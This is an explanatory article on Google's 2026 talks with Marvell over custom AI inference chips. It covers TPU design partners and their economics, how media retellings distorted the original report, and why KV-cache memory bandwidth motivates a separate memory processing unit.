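# Google's 2026 talks with Marvell on custom inference chips

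## How do Google's AI chips get designed and made?

Google designs its own AI processors, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and pays other companies to turn those designs into working chips. Broadcom, an American chip and software company, has long been the main one. On 19 April 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Google was negotiating with Marvell, a smaller American rival, over two new chips for running AI models. Google and Marvell signed a broad commercial agreement on 29 July. Many people read the April report as a step away from Broadcom. Whether it was one depends on what each company does and how it earns money, because several companies work on every TPU and their roles and income differ.

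### What a TPU is for

A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators, spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor can do that, along with everything else a computer needs. A TPU handles far fewer kinds of work so that it can multiply faster and with less electricity. It is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) with a matrix multiply unit at its core, in the industry terms used in Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)*. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, by Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues at Google (2026), reports that the second-generation unit was a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers, each with an adder, so it could do 32,768 operations at every tick of the chip's clock.

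The usual alternative is a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips and sells to almost anyone. Google still runs Nvidia GPUs in its cloud alongside its own chips (郑, 2026, *谷歌牵手Marvell扩军TPU，北美AI芯片股权网愈织愈密*).

Google started its TPU project because of speech recognition. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, recalled a rough estimate from the early 2010s that the company would have to double the number of computers in its data centres if hundreds of millions of people talked to Google for three minutes a day (Gartenberg, 2024, *TPU transformation*). The first TPU went into service in 2015. Its engineers expected to build fewer than 10,000 but built more than 100,000.

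The first TPU did only inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. Training is the earlier stage, in which a computer works through a large amount of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs are good. While the factory was still making the first TPU, Google's engineers realised that training was holding their researchers back, so they built the second generation for training.

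A company stops paying for a training run after some weeks or months, but it pays for inference every time somebody asks a question, so the cost of inference grows with the number of users (The Next Web, *Google is in talks with Marvell to build custom AI inference chips*, 2026). In a hypothetical case where an answer costs a tenth of a cent and a service gives five billion answers a day, inference costs about $1.8 billion a year. A chip that does the same work for a fifth less would save $365 million of that.

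Google advertises its chips on cost. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, its chief technologist for AI infrastructure, says the TPU 8i, an inference chip announced in April 2026, delivers 80% more performance per dollar than the previous generation, which would make each answer about 44% cheaper. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, has said that servers with Google's own chips earn back their cost in under a year, compared with just under two years for its AI servers overall (Liu 2026, *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year*). Both men are selling TPUs, so these are best-case figures. Jouppi and colleagues write that chip designers now rank performance per watt above performance per dollar, because power for new data centres has become hard to get.

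### Which TPU came out when

Google announced Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, in April 2025, not in April 2026 as The Next Web reported in its 19 April 2026 coverage of the Marvell talks. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s cloud-based AI Hypercomputer gets new workhorse with Ironwood TPU* (2025) covered the announcement on 9 April 2025. That November, *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* (Marini, 2025) confirmed on Google's blog that cloud customers could now use the chip. Google launched the eighth generation in April 2026, three days after The Information's report, and *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) described it on 22 April.

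| Generation | Year | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v1 | 2015 | Inference only, for Google's own use |
| TPU v2 | 2017 | First TPU for training |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | First with liquid cooling |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | First with optical switches between racks |
| TPU v5e, v5p | 2023 | A cheaper and a more powerful version |
| Trillium (sixth) | 2024 | Announced in May |
| Ironwood (seventh) | 2025 | Announced in April, open to cloud customers in November |
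| TPU 8t, TPU 8i (eighth) | 2026 | Announced in April, one chip for training and one for inference |

In November 2026, Google added two more systems to its eighth generation of TPUs. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) puts the total at four new TPU systems in a year.

By April 2026, Google had already designed Ironwood's successor, including a version for inference. A reader who mistakenly thinks Ironwood was brand new then will suppose that Google was talking to Marvell about replacing it.

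### From idea to data centre

A TPU takes two to three years to design, manufacture and install, so Google's architects have to guess what AI models will look like by then. They decide how many matrix units, how much memory and how many links to neighbouring chips the TPU will have. Norm Jouppi, one of the lead engineers, told Gartenberg that the team would rather give up the last 10 to 20% of optimisation than build something so specialised that it would be obsolete after a year. The approach worked, and Ironwood still follows the basic plan of the 2017 chip.

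Google does this architectural work itself, but outside companies do most of the next several steps. Marini contrasts Google with competitors who "rely on external vendors", which is fair for the architecture but wrong for the whole chip.

A design partner turns the chip's architecture into something a factory can produce. Its engineers convert a logical description of the chip into a map of transistors and wires, and check that signals arrive on time and that no part of the chip overheats. They also supply ready-made circuit blocks. Among the most valuable are serialiser/deserialiser circuits (SerDes), which send data off the chip at very high speed over a small number of wires. TPUs depend heavily on these circuits because thousands of chips have to work as one machine. Each Ironwood chip has six links to other chips, and each link carries 100 gigabytes a second in each direction. Broadcom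 has provided such circuits since the TPU programme began, according to the encyclopedia article *Tensor Processing Unit*. Google owns the plan of the chip and could take it to another partner, but the transfer would not automatically include the original partner's circuits.

The division of work between Google and its partners is not clear-cut. Layout is normally the partner's job, but Google's researchers have used their own AI system, AlphaChip, to produce layouts for the last three TPU generations up to Ironwood. The exact split on current TPUs is not public. In *Custom ASIC Is No Longer One Market*, Bajarin (2026) argues, based on checks with suppliers, that different partners now handle different parts while Google keeps most of the architecture.

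Broadcom is the largest of the three design partners that matter here. MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips, reportedly has a contract to help design a new TPU. Marvell's *Form 10-K* reports revenue of $8.2 billion in the year to January 2026, about three quarters of it from data centres. Marvell told its shareholders that custom chips bring in roughly a quarter of its data-centre revenue, which works out at about $1.5 billion.

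Once the layout is complete, the partner sends it to the factory for a first test production run, a step called tape-out. Engineers test the first chips for bugs before anyone orders large numbers. Mistakes are expensive and slow to fix after tape-out, because a correction usually requires new masks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern) and months of waiting for new samples.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures Google's AI chips. It makes chips to other companies' designs and sells none under its own brand. Marvell has no chip factories. Broadcom owns a few for specialised parts such as lasers and radio filters, but it outsources most of its wafer production to TSMC and others, according to its *Form 10-K*. Changing design partners therefore does little to reduce Google's dependence on TSMC, where production capacity is scarce. In May 2026 Johnny Shen, the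 chairman of Alchip, a smaller Taiwanese design partner, told the Taipei Times (2026) that chips from TSMC's 3-nanometre process might be in even greater demand than memory.

The next step, packaging, joins the processor to its memory. The first TPU used ordinary memory chips, and its processor often sat idle until data arrived. Since the second generation, Google has used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor in the same package so that data travels only a very short distance. The change raised the flow of data about thirtyfold. An Ironwood package holds two processor dies (single pieces of silicon) and eight HBM stacks, which together deliver 7,300 gigabytes a second.

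TSMC also does much of the industry's most advanced packaging, using a method called CoWoS, and a shortage of packaging capacity can delay a chip just as a shortage of wafers can. Gong Mingde of the research firm TrendForce told 郑 that Nvidia and Broadcom are the two biggest CoWoS customers. Gong expected Broadcom's share to rise from 13% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, mostly for TPUs. A partner's priority at TSMC is therefore part of what it can offer Google.

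TSMC or contractors such as Amkor and ASE then test the chips. A chip with a marginal defect can pass every factory test and later return wrong results without any error message, which may spoil a model in training. Google put a self-test circuit inside Ironwood's matrix units to catch such defects. It runs during manufacture, during new machines' trial period in the data centre, and in normal service.

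Finally, the chips go into racks. One rack holds 64 TPUs and the 16 ordinary computers that feed them data, and 144 racks make up a full Ironwood system of 9,216 chips. With the third generation, Google couldn't use any of a system's 1,024 chips until every chip and cable was in place. Since the fourth generation, optical switches have connected the racks, and Google can use each rack as soon as its 64 chips pass their tests.

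In April 2026, Broadcom disclosed an agreement to supply networking and other components for Google's racks until as late as 2031. It also sells whole racks of Ironwood chips. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ordered $10 billion worth of these racks and then another $11 billion worth, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*.

### Who gets paid, and for what

A design partner has two sources of income from a custom chip. The customer pays a one-off development fee, which the industry calls non-recurring engineering (NRE) and which covers the research, design and testing of a new chip. After that the partner earns a margin on every chip it supplies. If F is the fee, D what the development really cost, N the number of chips, P the price of each and C the cost of making it, then

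profit = (F − D) + N × (P − C)

Suppose a chip costs $6,000 to make and the partner sells it for $10,000, after charging a separate fee that exactly covers development. The partner would earn $200 million on 50,000 chips and $8 billion on two million. At the higher volume, the customer pays far more for the partner's margin than for development.

Bajarin estimates that partners' percentage margins range from the teens, for firms that mainly do the physical design and manage production, to the mid-50s, for those that take on the whole job. DIGITIMES reported in December 2025 that even Broadcom, the top company in the field, earns lower gross margins on custom chips than on its other products.

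The two kinds of income also arrive at different times. SemiWiki's *Net Income Up YoY Despite Revenue Decline* (2026) reports that, for 2026, Alchip expected development fees from a new chip nearing tape-out and revenue from shipments of an older design. The fees don't always cover the work, and Marvell lists among its business risks that customers may refuse to pay development costs or may pay too little. A partner might well accept a loss on development to win the production orders, but it would recover that loss only if the orders came.

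The partner pays TSMC and the packaging and testing firms out of the price of each chip, and it often has to commit before it receives any money. Marvell places firm orders with suppliers up to 26 weeks ahead of delivery, occasionally before the customer has placed a binding order. A note to its accounts, *Commitments and Contingencies*, shows $1.87 billion promised to factories and to test and assembly firms for the fiscal year that began in February 2026. That sum covers all of Marvell's products and equals nearly a quarter of the previous year's revenue.

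Instead of supplying the finished chip, a partner can sell only design services. It then collects a fee for the engineering, perhaps with a licence for its circuits, and the customer buys the wafers and packaging itself. The customer saves most of the partner's margin but has to book factory capacity, hold stock and keep down the share of chips that fail. Alchip's management calls these skills essential in SemiWiki's *Cloud giants’ shift to ASICs for cost/performance efficiency*. Alchip has an interest in saying so because it sells them, but a company that wants millions of chips does need them. Contracts can also combine the two models, with the customer buying some components and the partner buying the rest.

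Broadcom's agreement with Google covers finished chips, since it commits Broadcom to "develop and supply" future TPUs. The Next Web described the job Marvell and Google were discussing in April as a "design-services role". If that was right, even a very successful inference chip would have earned Marvell much less per unit than Broadcom makes on a TPU, and Google would have had to deal directly with TSMC.

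## What did the April 2026 report say, and how firm was it?

The phrase "design-services role" comes from The Next Web. It doesn't appear in the free opening of The Information's article or in either of Reuters' two stories about the talks. Nearly all the April coverage of the talks is based on The Information's article, most of which is behind a paywall. Many details therefore reached the public through other people's summaries, which changed some of them.

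### One article and its sources

Qianer Liu's article appeared on 19 April. In the free opening, Liu writes that Google is in talks with Marvell to develop two chips, citing two people with direct knowledge of the discussions. One is a memory processing unit that would work alongside Google's TPU, and the other is a new TPU specifically for running AI models. Liu links the talks to rising demand for inference and mentions that Nvidia released its own inference chip in March, using technology licensed from the start-up Groq.

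Journalists normally use "direct knowledge" only for people who took part in the talks or saw the documents. Two such people are a decent basis for reporting that talks are going on, but a weaker one for quantities and dates, which are mostly hopes early in a negotiation. Liu doesn't name them, so readers can't tell whether they worked for Google, Marvell or somebody else. That matters a little because either company could gain from a leak. News of a Google order lifts Marvell's share price, and news of a rival supplier might help Google bargain with Broadcom.

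Reuters picked up the story the same day. Christy, in *Google in talks with Marvell to build new AI chips*, described the same two chips and added that the companies hoped to finish designing the first, the memory processing unit, as soon as 2027 and then hand it over for test production. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Neither Google nor Marvell had responded to its questions by then, or by Monday, when Singh (2026) followed up in *Marvell shares gain on report of deal talks with Google*. Companies rarely discuss unfinished negotiations, so their silence isn't evidence for or against the report.

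The fullest public summary is *Google Seeks Partnership with Marvell to Develop AI Inference Chips* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It reports that Google planned nearly two million memory processing units, but the sources warned that the talks were at an early stage and the number could change. It also cites a Google employee who said that Google already had plans for inference chips and sped them up after Nvidia's launch. The Decoder's *Google plans nearly two million new AI chips* and Malik's *MRVL Stock Bucks War-Linked Market Selloff* (2026), a piece for retail investors, include some of the same details.

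| Claim | Closest public source |
|---|---|
| Google and Marvell are discussing two chips | The Information, free opening |
| One is a memory processing unit to work alongside TPUs | The Information, free opening |
| The other is a new TPU for running models | The Information, free opening |
| The memory unit's design could be ready as soon as 2027, with test production to follow | Reuters (Christy) |
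| Google plans nearly two million memory units | Wallstreetcn, The Decoder |
| The talks are early and the number may change | Wallstreetcn |
| The memory unit and the TPU would split the work according to computing and memory needs | Wallstreetcn, The Decoder |
| Marvell would design the chips exclusively for Google | Wallstreetcn, Malik |
| The second chip has no clear schedule or quantity, and TSMC may or may not make the new chips | Wallstreetcn |
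| Marvell would have a "design-services role" | The Next Web |

The summaries disagree about the two companies' history. Malik says Google had previously bought only off-the-shelf data-centre chips from Marvell. Wallstreetcn gives the example of controllers for CXL, a standard that lets servers share memory. But The Next Web lists Axion, Google's own general-purpose server processor, among the chips Marvell had worked on. If that is right, Marvell had already worked on a custom chip for Google, though not on a TPU.

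### How much weight can the two million bear?

For scale, Wallstreetcn compares the two million memory units with Morgan Stanley's estimate that Google will produce about six million TPUs in 2027. If the design is ready in 2027 at the earliest and test production comes after that, Google would install the memory units next to TPUs from 2028 or later, so the 2027 estimate can't be used to work out a ratio of one memory unit to three TPUs. The two million also has no stated period, so it could be one year's production or the total over the life of the chip.

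Google's early guesses about volumes have been far off before, as with the first TPU, even though its engineers already had a design for that chip. In April 2026 the memory processing unit had no finished design and, according to The Next Web, no signed contract. The figure is best read as a sign that Google was considering a chip for its main fleet rather than an experimental one.

Some later coverage also presented the figure less precisely. The Decoder leaves out the warning that the talks were early. Its headline says "nearly two million new AI chips", and only the article text explains that these are all memory units. Wallstreetcn is similarly unclear in its introduction, where the figure follows a description of both chips. A reader who skims either page could think Google had planned two million inference TPUs, but no one has reported a quantity for that chip.

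The schedule changed in much the same way as other outlets repeated it. Reuters wrote "as soon as next year", which was the earliest date the companies hoped for. The Decoder wrote that a design was expected "by next year", which sounds more like a deadline. Two days after the original article, the newsletter Briefs wrote that "designs", in the plural, should be final by next year, which gave the inference TPU a date it never had.

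The two people were right about their main claim, that Google and Marvell were negotiating. The companies signed an agreement in July, which BNN Bloomberg's *Marvell gives Google option to buy US$12.2 billion stake* (2026) covered when Marvell disclosed it in August. But the signing doesn't show whether Google was considering two million memory units in April.

### What the retellings added

Several outlets reported the talks as a deal. The headline of Business Today's *Google to partner with Marvell to develop new AI chips* (2026) presents the partnership as settled, but the article describes only reported discussions. Ranasinghe's *Marvell Technology To Develop Custom AI Chips To Google* (2026) has the same mismatch. Briefs went further and explained why Google was "splitting the contract", although Google had no contract with Marvell at the time.

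By 22 April, at least one investment website said the talks were at a "late stage" and credited the news to a Reuters exclusive. Reuters had no exclusive; both of its stories credit The Information, and neither gives a stage. Wallstreetcn and the technology news site BTW Media both say the talks were at an early stage. Mujtaba's *Google Reportedly Pulls Marvell Into a Two-Chip TPU Plan*, which quotes the free opening of The Information's report, calls the stage a mystery, which is fair for anyone who has read only that opening.

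The story came from one report by The Information, which Reuters repeated but could not verify. BTW Media attributes its account to both outlets, as though there were two reports. The volume of coverage on 20 April made the story look better confirmed than it was.

The largest addition was Singh's statement on Monday that Google "might be looking to diversify from Broadcom" because demand for its chips was surging. This was Reuters's own reading of the news. Knobloch's *Marvell*, for the German technology site heise, attributes almost the same sentence to The Information, without the "might". Knobloch may well have taken it from Reuters. Still, Liu's full article probably did discuss Broadcom, since Wallstreetcn and The Decoder both give Broadcom's fee on each TPU as a reason for the talks.

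Google may want more suppliers without planning to leave Broadcom. Earlier that month, the two companies had announced an agreement that runs through 2031. Wallstreetcn's headline refers to an "accelerating shift away from Broadcom", but the article concludes that Google is adding options, not switching completely. The Next Web reached the same conclusion on the first day. Neither outlet had evidence that Google had decided to drop Broadcom.

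### How investors reacted

Marvell's shares rose at once, then lost part of the gain. According to Malik, they were up roughly 10% overnight and 5.8% early on Monday morning. Yahoo Finance's *Marvell falls back after reports on Google AI chip talks* reported a rise of about 3.3% in regular trading that morning, before it shrank further. Other accounts from the same day give 5% or 6%. That evening, the Miami Herald's *Marvell adds $5B in market cap on potential partnership* put the increase in Marvell's value at about $5 billion. That is about 4% of the $122 billion Singh gives as the starting value, not the 6% in the same article. Investors traded 38.7 million Marvell shares that day, 87% more than the three-month average.

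Broadcom closed 1.7% lower, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 0.2%, according to Yahoo Finance's *Stock Market Today, April 20*. Some of Broadcom's drop may be due to the Google news, but it is hard to say how much. Tension between the United States and Iran had risen over the weekend, and Nvidia, AMD and Intel were also down 0.8% to 1.7% before the market opened.

Investors were already very optimistic about Marvell before the report. Nvidia had invested $2 billion in the company at the end of March, and Marvell's shares had already gained more than 40% in April. Marvell traded at about 33 times the next year's expected earnings, compared with about 28 times for Broadcom. In *New Player in Google’s Ecosystem?* (2026), the broker XTB described the day's moves as driven by narrative and saw no sign that Google was abandoning its arrangement with Broadcom.

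Analysts at the investment firm Wedbush were more optimistic. According to Ranasinghe, they thought work for Google could add meaningfully to Marvell's revenue from 2027. That is hard to reconcile with the reported schedule, because a chip whose design is finished in 2027 at the earliest would hardly ship in large numbers that year. Any revenue in 2027 would probably be mostly development fees.

### What JPMorgan denied

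According to Yahoo Finance, JPMorgan analysts said the same Monday that it was false that Marvell had "won" Google's TPU business. They argued that Google was still engaging several chip companies and that Broadcom remained the clear incumbent in TPU design. Banks write such notes for their clients, so the public has to rely on press accounts. Ranasinghe gives the denial in almost identical words, which suggests that the two accounts drew on a shared text rather than on separate readings of the note.

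Liu reported that Google and Marvell were in talks, not that Marvell had won anything, and this is consistent with Google still engaging several partners. JPMorgan's denial applies to the headlines that announced a partnership, not to the original article. Yahoo Finance blurred this distinction with a headline saying that analysts disputed the reports of talks.

Besides the denial, JPMorgan's note said that Marvell was in "more substantive talks" about an LPU project and about networking support, according to *JPMorgan says Marvell stock TPU business reports are false* on the financial site Investing.com. LPU stands for language processing unit, the name that Groq and Nvidia use for their inference chip. In August, JPMorgan analyst Harlan Sur still recommended Marvell's shares, according to Benzinga's *Analyst Calls Marvell A Top Chip Pick As AI Demand Builds* (2026).

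An undated Newsquawk headline, *Citrini Analyst says JPM's supply chain survey indicates*, also points towards an LPU. It reports that Google and Marvell are developing a processor based on SRAM, very fast memory on the same piece of silicon as the computing circuits, and compares the processor to Groq's chip. This is weak evidence, because it is one firm's analyst describing another firm's survey, but it is consistent with the Investing.com account.

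If JPMorgan's LPU project and Liu's memory processing unit are the same chip, the bank was supporting one half of the report while casting doubt on the other. Mujtaba also thought the memory unit sounded like Nvidia's Groq-based product, though this was a guess from the name and short description. Yahoo Finance instead connects the unit with CXL. The name "memory processing unit" would suit either kind of chip, but an LPU does much of the model's computing itself, whereas a CXL chip mainly gives other processors access to more memory.

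## Why might a TPU need a separate memory processor?

An LPU and a CXL chip are very different circuits, but both address the same weakness. While a TPU generates text, most of its multipliers sit idle because the numbers they need haven't arrived from memory. Google has not published the design of the memory processing unit, but the reasons for wanting one can be inferred from how language models work and from specifications that Google does publish.

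### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer has its own large grids of fixed numbers called weights. In every layer, the computer multiplies each token by some of these weights to get three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value.

Next comes attention, the step that lets a token draw on earlier text. The computer compares the newest token's query with the key of every token so far. The closer the match, the more that token's value counts in a weighted average. If q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of each list, then

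output = Σᵢ softmax(q · kᵢ / √d) × vᵢ

Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Each layer runs many of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel, then passes the results through the rest of its weights.

Inference starts with prefill, in which the computer processes the whole prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the computer can work on them in parallel, as it does in training. The next stage, decode, produces the answer. The computing magazine ACM Queue explains that decode has to produce tokens one at a time because each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

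The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the computer keeps them in memory. This store is the KV cache. Without it, every step would process the entire growing text again from scratch, according to imec's *What is your GPU*, a guide from a Belgian chip research institute. Prefill fills the cache. Decode then repeats these steps in every layer for each new token:

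1. Read some of the layer's weights and compute the new token's query, key and value.
2. Add the new key and value to the cache.
3. Read all the keys in the cache and compare them with the query.
4. Read all the values in the cache and average them.
5. Read the layer's remaining weights and multiply the result by them.

After the last layer, the model outputs one token and starts again at the first layer. A 1,000-token answer from an 80-layer model takes 80,000 passes through this list.

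### Why the multipliers sit idle during decode

A chip can run short of computing power or of memory bandwidth, the rate at which data arrives from memory. To see which one matters for a given task, engineers calculate its arithmetic intensity:

arithmetic intensity = operations ÷ bytes read

Dividing a chip's peak computing rate by its memory bandwidth gives the arithmetic intensity, in operations per byte, at which both are fully used. Below that intensity, memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed and some of the multipliers are idle.

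Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a peak of 2,307 trillion operations a second for 2-byte numbers and a memory bandwidth of 7,380 gigabytes a second. An Ironwood chip must therefore perform about 313 operations for every byte it reads to reach that peak. Ironwood is a fair basis for comparison because it was still the newest TPU on general sale in November 2026, when Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon".

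Prefill easily passes this mark. Each 2-byte weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a 1,000-token prompt needs 2,000 operations per weight, or 1,000 per byte. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, an older study of models with more than 500 billion weights, reports that TPU v4 chips reached 76% of their peak when they processed prompts in large batches. Decode processes only one new token per user at a time, so with a single user each weight takes part in just one operation per byte, and an Ironwood chip would work at about 0.3% of its peak.

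The usual remedy is to serve many users at once. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to the newest token of every user in the group, so the intensity rises in proportion to the number of users. About 313 users would keep Ironwood busy on this part of the work. Many recent models need far more because they use a "mixture of experts", which sends each token to only a few of many blocks of weights, called experts. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, an average expert handles one user in 32, and it takes about 10,000 users to reach the same intensity.

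Grouping users does not reduce the number of bytes read per operation in attention. Each user has a different conversation and so a different cache, which cannot be used for anyone else's tokens (except where several conversations begin with the same text). Doubling the number of users therefore doubles both the operations and the bytes. MatX, a chip start-up, describes a small model with 8 billion weights that serves 128 users with 8,192 tokens each. At one byte per number, the chip has to read 280 GB of cache in each step, more than 30 times the size of the model. The cache in this example is larger than in most recent designs because every head has its own keys and values, but 8,192 tokens is short for an AI agent that works through long documents.

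The mismatch has grown. Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, but their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold, according to Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). Both work at Google, and their article appeared in January, three months before news of the Marvell talks. The obvious solution is to add more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but they estimate that the price per gigabyte of an HBM stack rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary server memory fell to about half its 2022 price. All memory prices then jumped in 2026, though Ma and Patterson expect the two prices to keep diverging in the long run.

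### A conversation of 100,000 tokens

Take an illustrative model with 80 layers. Each layer has 64 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so eight query heads share each set of keys and values. Every list has 128 numbers of 2 bytes each. One token then adds

2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes × 80 layers = 327,680 bytes

to the cache, where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. At 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the cache takes up 32.8 GB. An Ironwood chip has about 206 GB of memory, so six such conversations would nearly fill it and leave no room for the model.

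The TPU has to reread all 32.8 GB of the cache for each new token. For each earlier token in each layer, every query head uses 256 operations to compare the query with the key and another 256 to add the value to the average. With 64 heads, that makes 32,768 operations on 4,096 bytes, or 8 operations per byte. Ironwood needs 313 operations per byte to use its full computing power, so during attention it uses less than 3% of it. Reading the cache takes 4.4 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take about 0.11 milliseconds at full speed.

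Now suppose the model has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB. The table shows how much data the TPUs read for each token they produce, if every user has a 100,000-token conversation.

| Users at once | Weights, per token | Cache, per token | Cache as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 GB | 32.8 GB | 19% |
| 8 | 17.5 GB | 32.8 GB | 65% |
| 64 | 2.2 GB | 32.8 GB | 94% |
| 313 | 0.4 GB | 32.8 GB | 99% |

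The weights are the main demand on memory with a single user, but they hardly matter with 64 users, whose caches alone fill the memory of more than ten Ironwood chips. An operator has to serve more users to use the multipliers well, but each additional user needs another 32.8 GB of expensive memory.

Storing the cache at lower precision reduces its size but does not fix the imbalance between computing power and memory bandwidth. A 4-bit cache would take up a quarter of the space and raise attention to 32 operations per byte. But by Gupta and Mugazambi's specifications, a TPU 8i needs about 1,170 operations per byte to run at full speed at that precision, so it too would use less than 3% of its peak. TPU 8i Max has the same ratio because it puts two TPU 8i chips in one package, doubling both computing power and bandwidth, as Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems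 for agents and security* explains.

### Moving attention to the memory

Multiplying by the weights and computing attention suit different hardware. For the example model, a chip with all of Ironwood's memory bandwidth would need about 59 trillion operations a second to compute attention as fast as its memory supplied the data, roughly a fortieth of Ironwood's rate. A designer could therefore keep the caches in separate memory with a small processor next to it, and leave multiplying by the weights to the TPU. That would match the division of work described in The Decoder's summary of the April report.

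The TPU would send the new token's query, key and value to the small processor, which would add the key and value to the cache, compute attention and return the result. For one user and one layer, the link between the two chips would carry this much data:

| Data | Size |
|---|---|
| Queries (64 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes) | 16,384 bytes |
| New keys and values | 4,096 bytes |
| Attention result, sent back | 16,384 bytes |
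| Total | about 37 KB |
| For comparison: that layer's whole cache | about 410 MB |

The small messages for all 80 layers are together about 11,000 times smaller than the cache. Sending them over one of Ironwood's 100 GB per second links would take about 0.03 milliseconds. Moving the whole cache to the TPU over the same link would take a third of a second for every token, which is too slow for a chatbot, let alone an agent.

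This saves traffic on the link, but the small processor still needs fast memory because it has to read 410 MB per layer. The comparison also holds only if the cache is outside the TPU. If the cache fits in the TPU's own HBM, nothing has to cross a link. The case for a separate chip is therefore strongest when long conversations take up so much HBM that the TPU can't serve enough users at once. With the caches elsewhere, the TPU could serve hundreds of users and keep its multipliers busy.

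The price is a round trip in every layer. The TPU can't finish a layer until the attention result comes back, and it can't start the next layer until it has finished this one. The added delay per token is

delay = number of layers × 2 × one-way latency

If a message takes one microsecond each way, 80 layers add 0.16 milliseconds per token. That is small compared with the 4.4 milliseconds Ironwood takes just to read the cache. At ten microseconds each way, the delay is 1.6 milliseconds per token, or 1.6 seconds over a 1,000-token answer. Both latencies are assumptions, since the details of the link and the chip are unknown. They would have to include the time software takes to start work on the other side of the link.

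Sending attention to a separate chip would slow down short conversations. An Ironwood chip can read a 1,000-token cache in 0.04 milliseconds, which is less time than the messages between chips would take, even over the fast link. The break-even point is about 4,000 tokens, and below that the answer would be slower however fast the other chip's memory is. A sensible system would therefore send attention away only for long conversations. It could also let the TPU work on a second group of users while it waits for the first group's results. This would keep the multipliers busy, although each user would still experience the delay.

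Ma and Patterson emphasize this kind of delay. Engineers built the networks of AI supercomputers mainly for training, which sends large blocks of data and needs bandwidth. Decode sends small messages often, so latency matters more. But extra memory can also reduce latency, because a model that fits on fewer chips needs fewer hops between them. Whether a memory processor makes answers faster or slower overall depends on which effect is larger.

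### What kind of chip could it be?

At least four designs would fit the name "memory processing unit", and they differ in where attention happens.

| Design | Where attention runs | What crosses the link in the example | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory expander | TPU | Up to 32.8 GB for every token | Marvell Structera X |
| Pooled cache store | TPU | 32.8 GB once, when a conversation resumes | Marvell Photonic Fabric |
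| Near-memory attention chip | Companion chip | About 3 MB for every token, in 80 round trips | Marvell Structera A, with general-purpose cores |
| Logic under the HBM stack | Bottom layer of the memory stack | About 3 MB for every token, inside the package | Research proposals |

A **memory expander**, the simplest of the four, connects ordinary memory modules to a processor through CXL and does little or no calculation. Marvell (2026) sells such chips as Structera X and says it developed them closely with large cloud companies, which it doesn't name. They can also let a cloud company reuse its existing memory. An expander lets a server hold more data, but it is poorly suited to holding a cache in active use. Ma and Patterson put the bandwidth of a standard DDR5 memory module at 51 GB a second, so one module would need 0.64 seconds to deliver the example's cache, and the TPU would need the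 whole cache again for the next token.

A pooled cache store, shared by many processors, avoids this problem because it holds the caches of conversations that have paused, for example while a user reads an answer or an agent waits for a search result. Marvell calls such a cache "warm". When the conversation resumes, the TPU loads the cache back into its own memory once. Without the store, it would have to repeat the prefill. For the example model at 100,000 tokens, that takes about 27 quadrillion operations, or 12 seconds on one Ironwood chip running at its peak speed. Loading the cache over a 100 GB per second link takes a third of a second.

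Marvell's product for this is Photonic Fabric, which uses light to connect processors to shared memory up to 50 metres away. It can hold up to 32 terabytes of cache, enough for more than 900 of the example's conversations. Marvell says that it increases the number of tokens a data centre produces by up to two to three times. The announcement doesn't name a model, baseline or test, so this figure remains a marketing claim until someone measures it.

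Marvell also offers a cheaper, slower tier. Its Bravera SC6 controls solid-state drives, which would hold caches in flash memory, and the company expected to send customers the first samples in the last quarter of 2026. At the 4 GB a second that Ma and Patterson assume for a flash card, the example's cache would take about eight seconds to load. Flash also wears out with repeated writing, so Ma and Patterson rule out a newer kind of stacked flash for caches that change with every token, though they recommend it for weights. Storing a paused conversation causes less wear, because the computer writes the cache only once.

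Either kind of store needs software that decides what to move and when. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists cache offloading as work still to be done on the TPU software that Google offers outside customers. Google's internal software may well be further along.

A **near-memory attention chip** is the design from the worked example, and Marvell already sells a distantly related chip, Structera A. It contains 16 Arm processor cores and sits between a server's main processor and its memory, according to TechInsights' *Marvell’s Structera A Brings Near-memory Processing to CXL* (2025). Customers were testing samples in May 2025. Ma and Patterson name Structera A as an example of near-memory processing, so Google researchers were discussing Marvell's chip in print before the April report. They also thank Norm Jouppi and Amin Vahdat, two of the people in charge of TPUs, for comments on the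 article. Jouppi and Vahdat therefore knew of the idea, but this doesn't show that Google had chosen it.

Structera A itself would be much too slow for the example. It uses ordinary DDR memory, and even a dozen DDR5 modules would need more than 50 milliseconds to read the cache for one token. Ma and Patterson's rough figures for different kinds of memory show how much hardware it would take to match Ironwood's bandwidth:

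| Memory | Units needed | Power | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stacks | 5 | 200 watts | 240 GB |
| LPDDR5 modules (low-power memory) | 145 | 435 watts | 2,320 GB |
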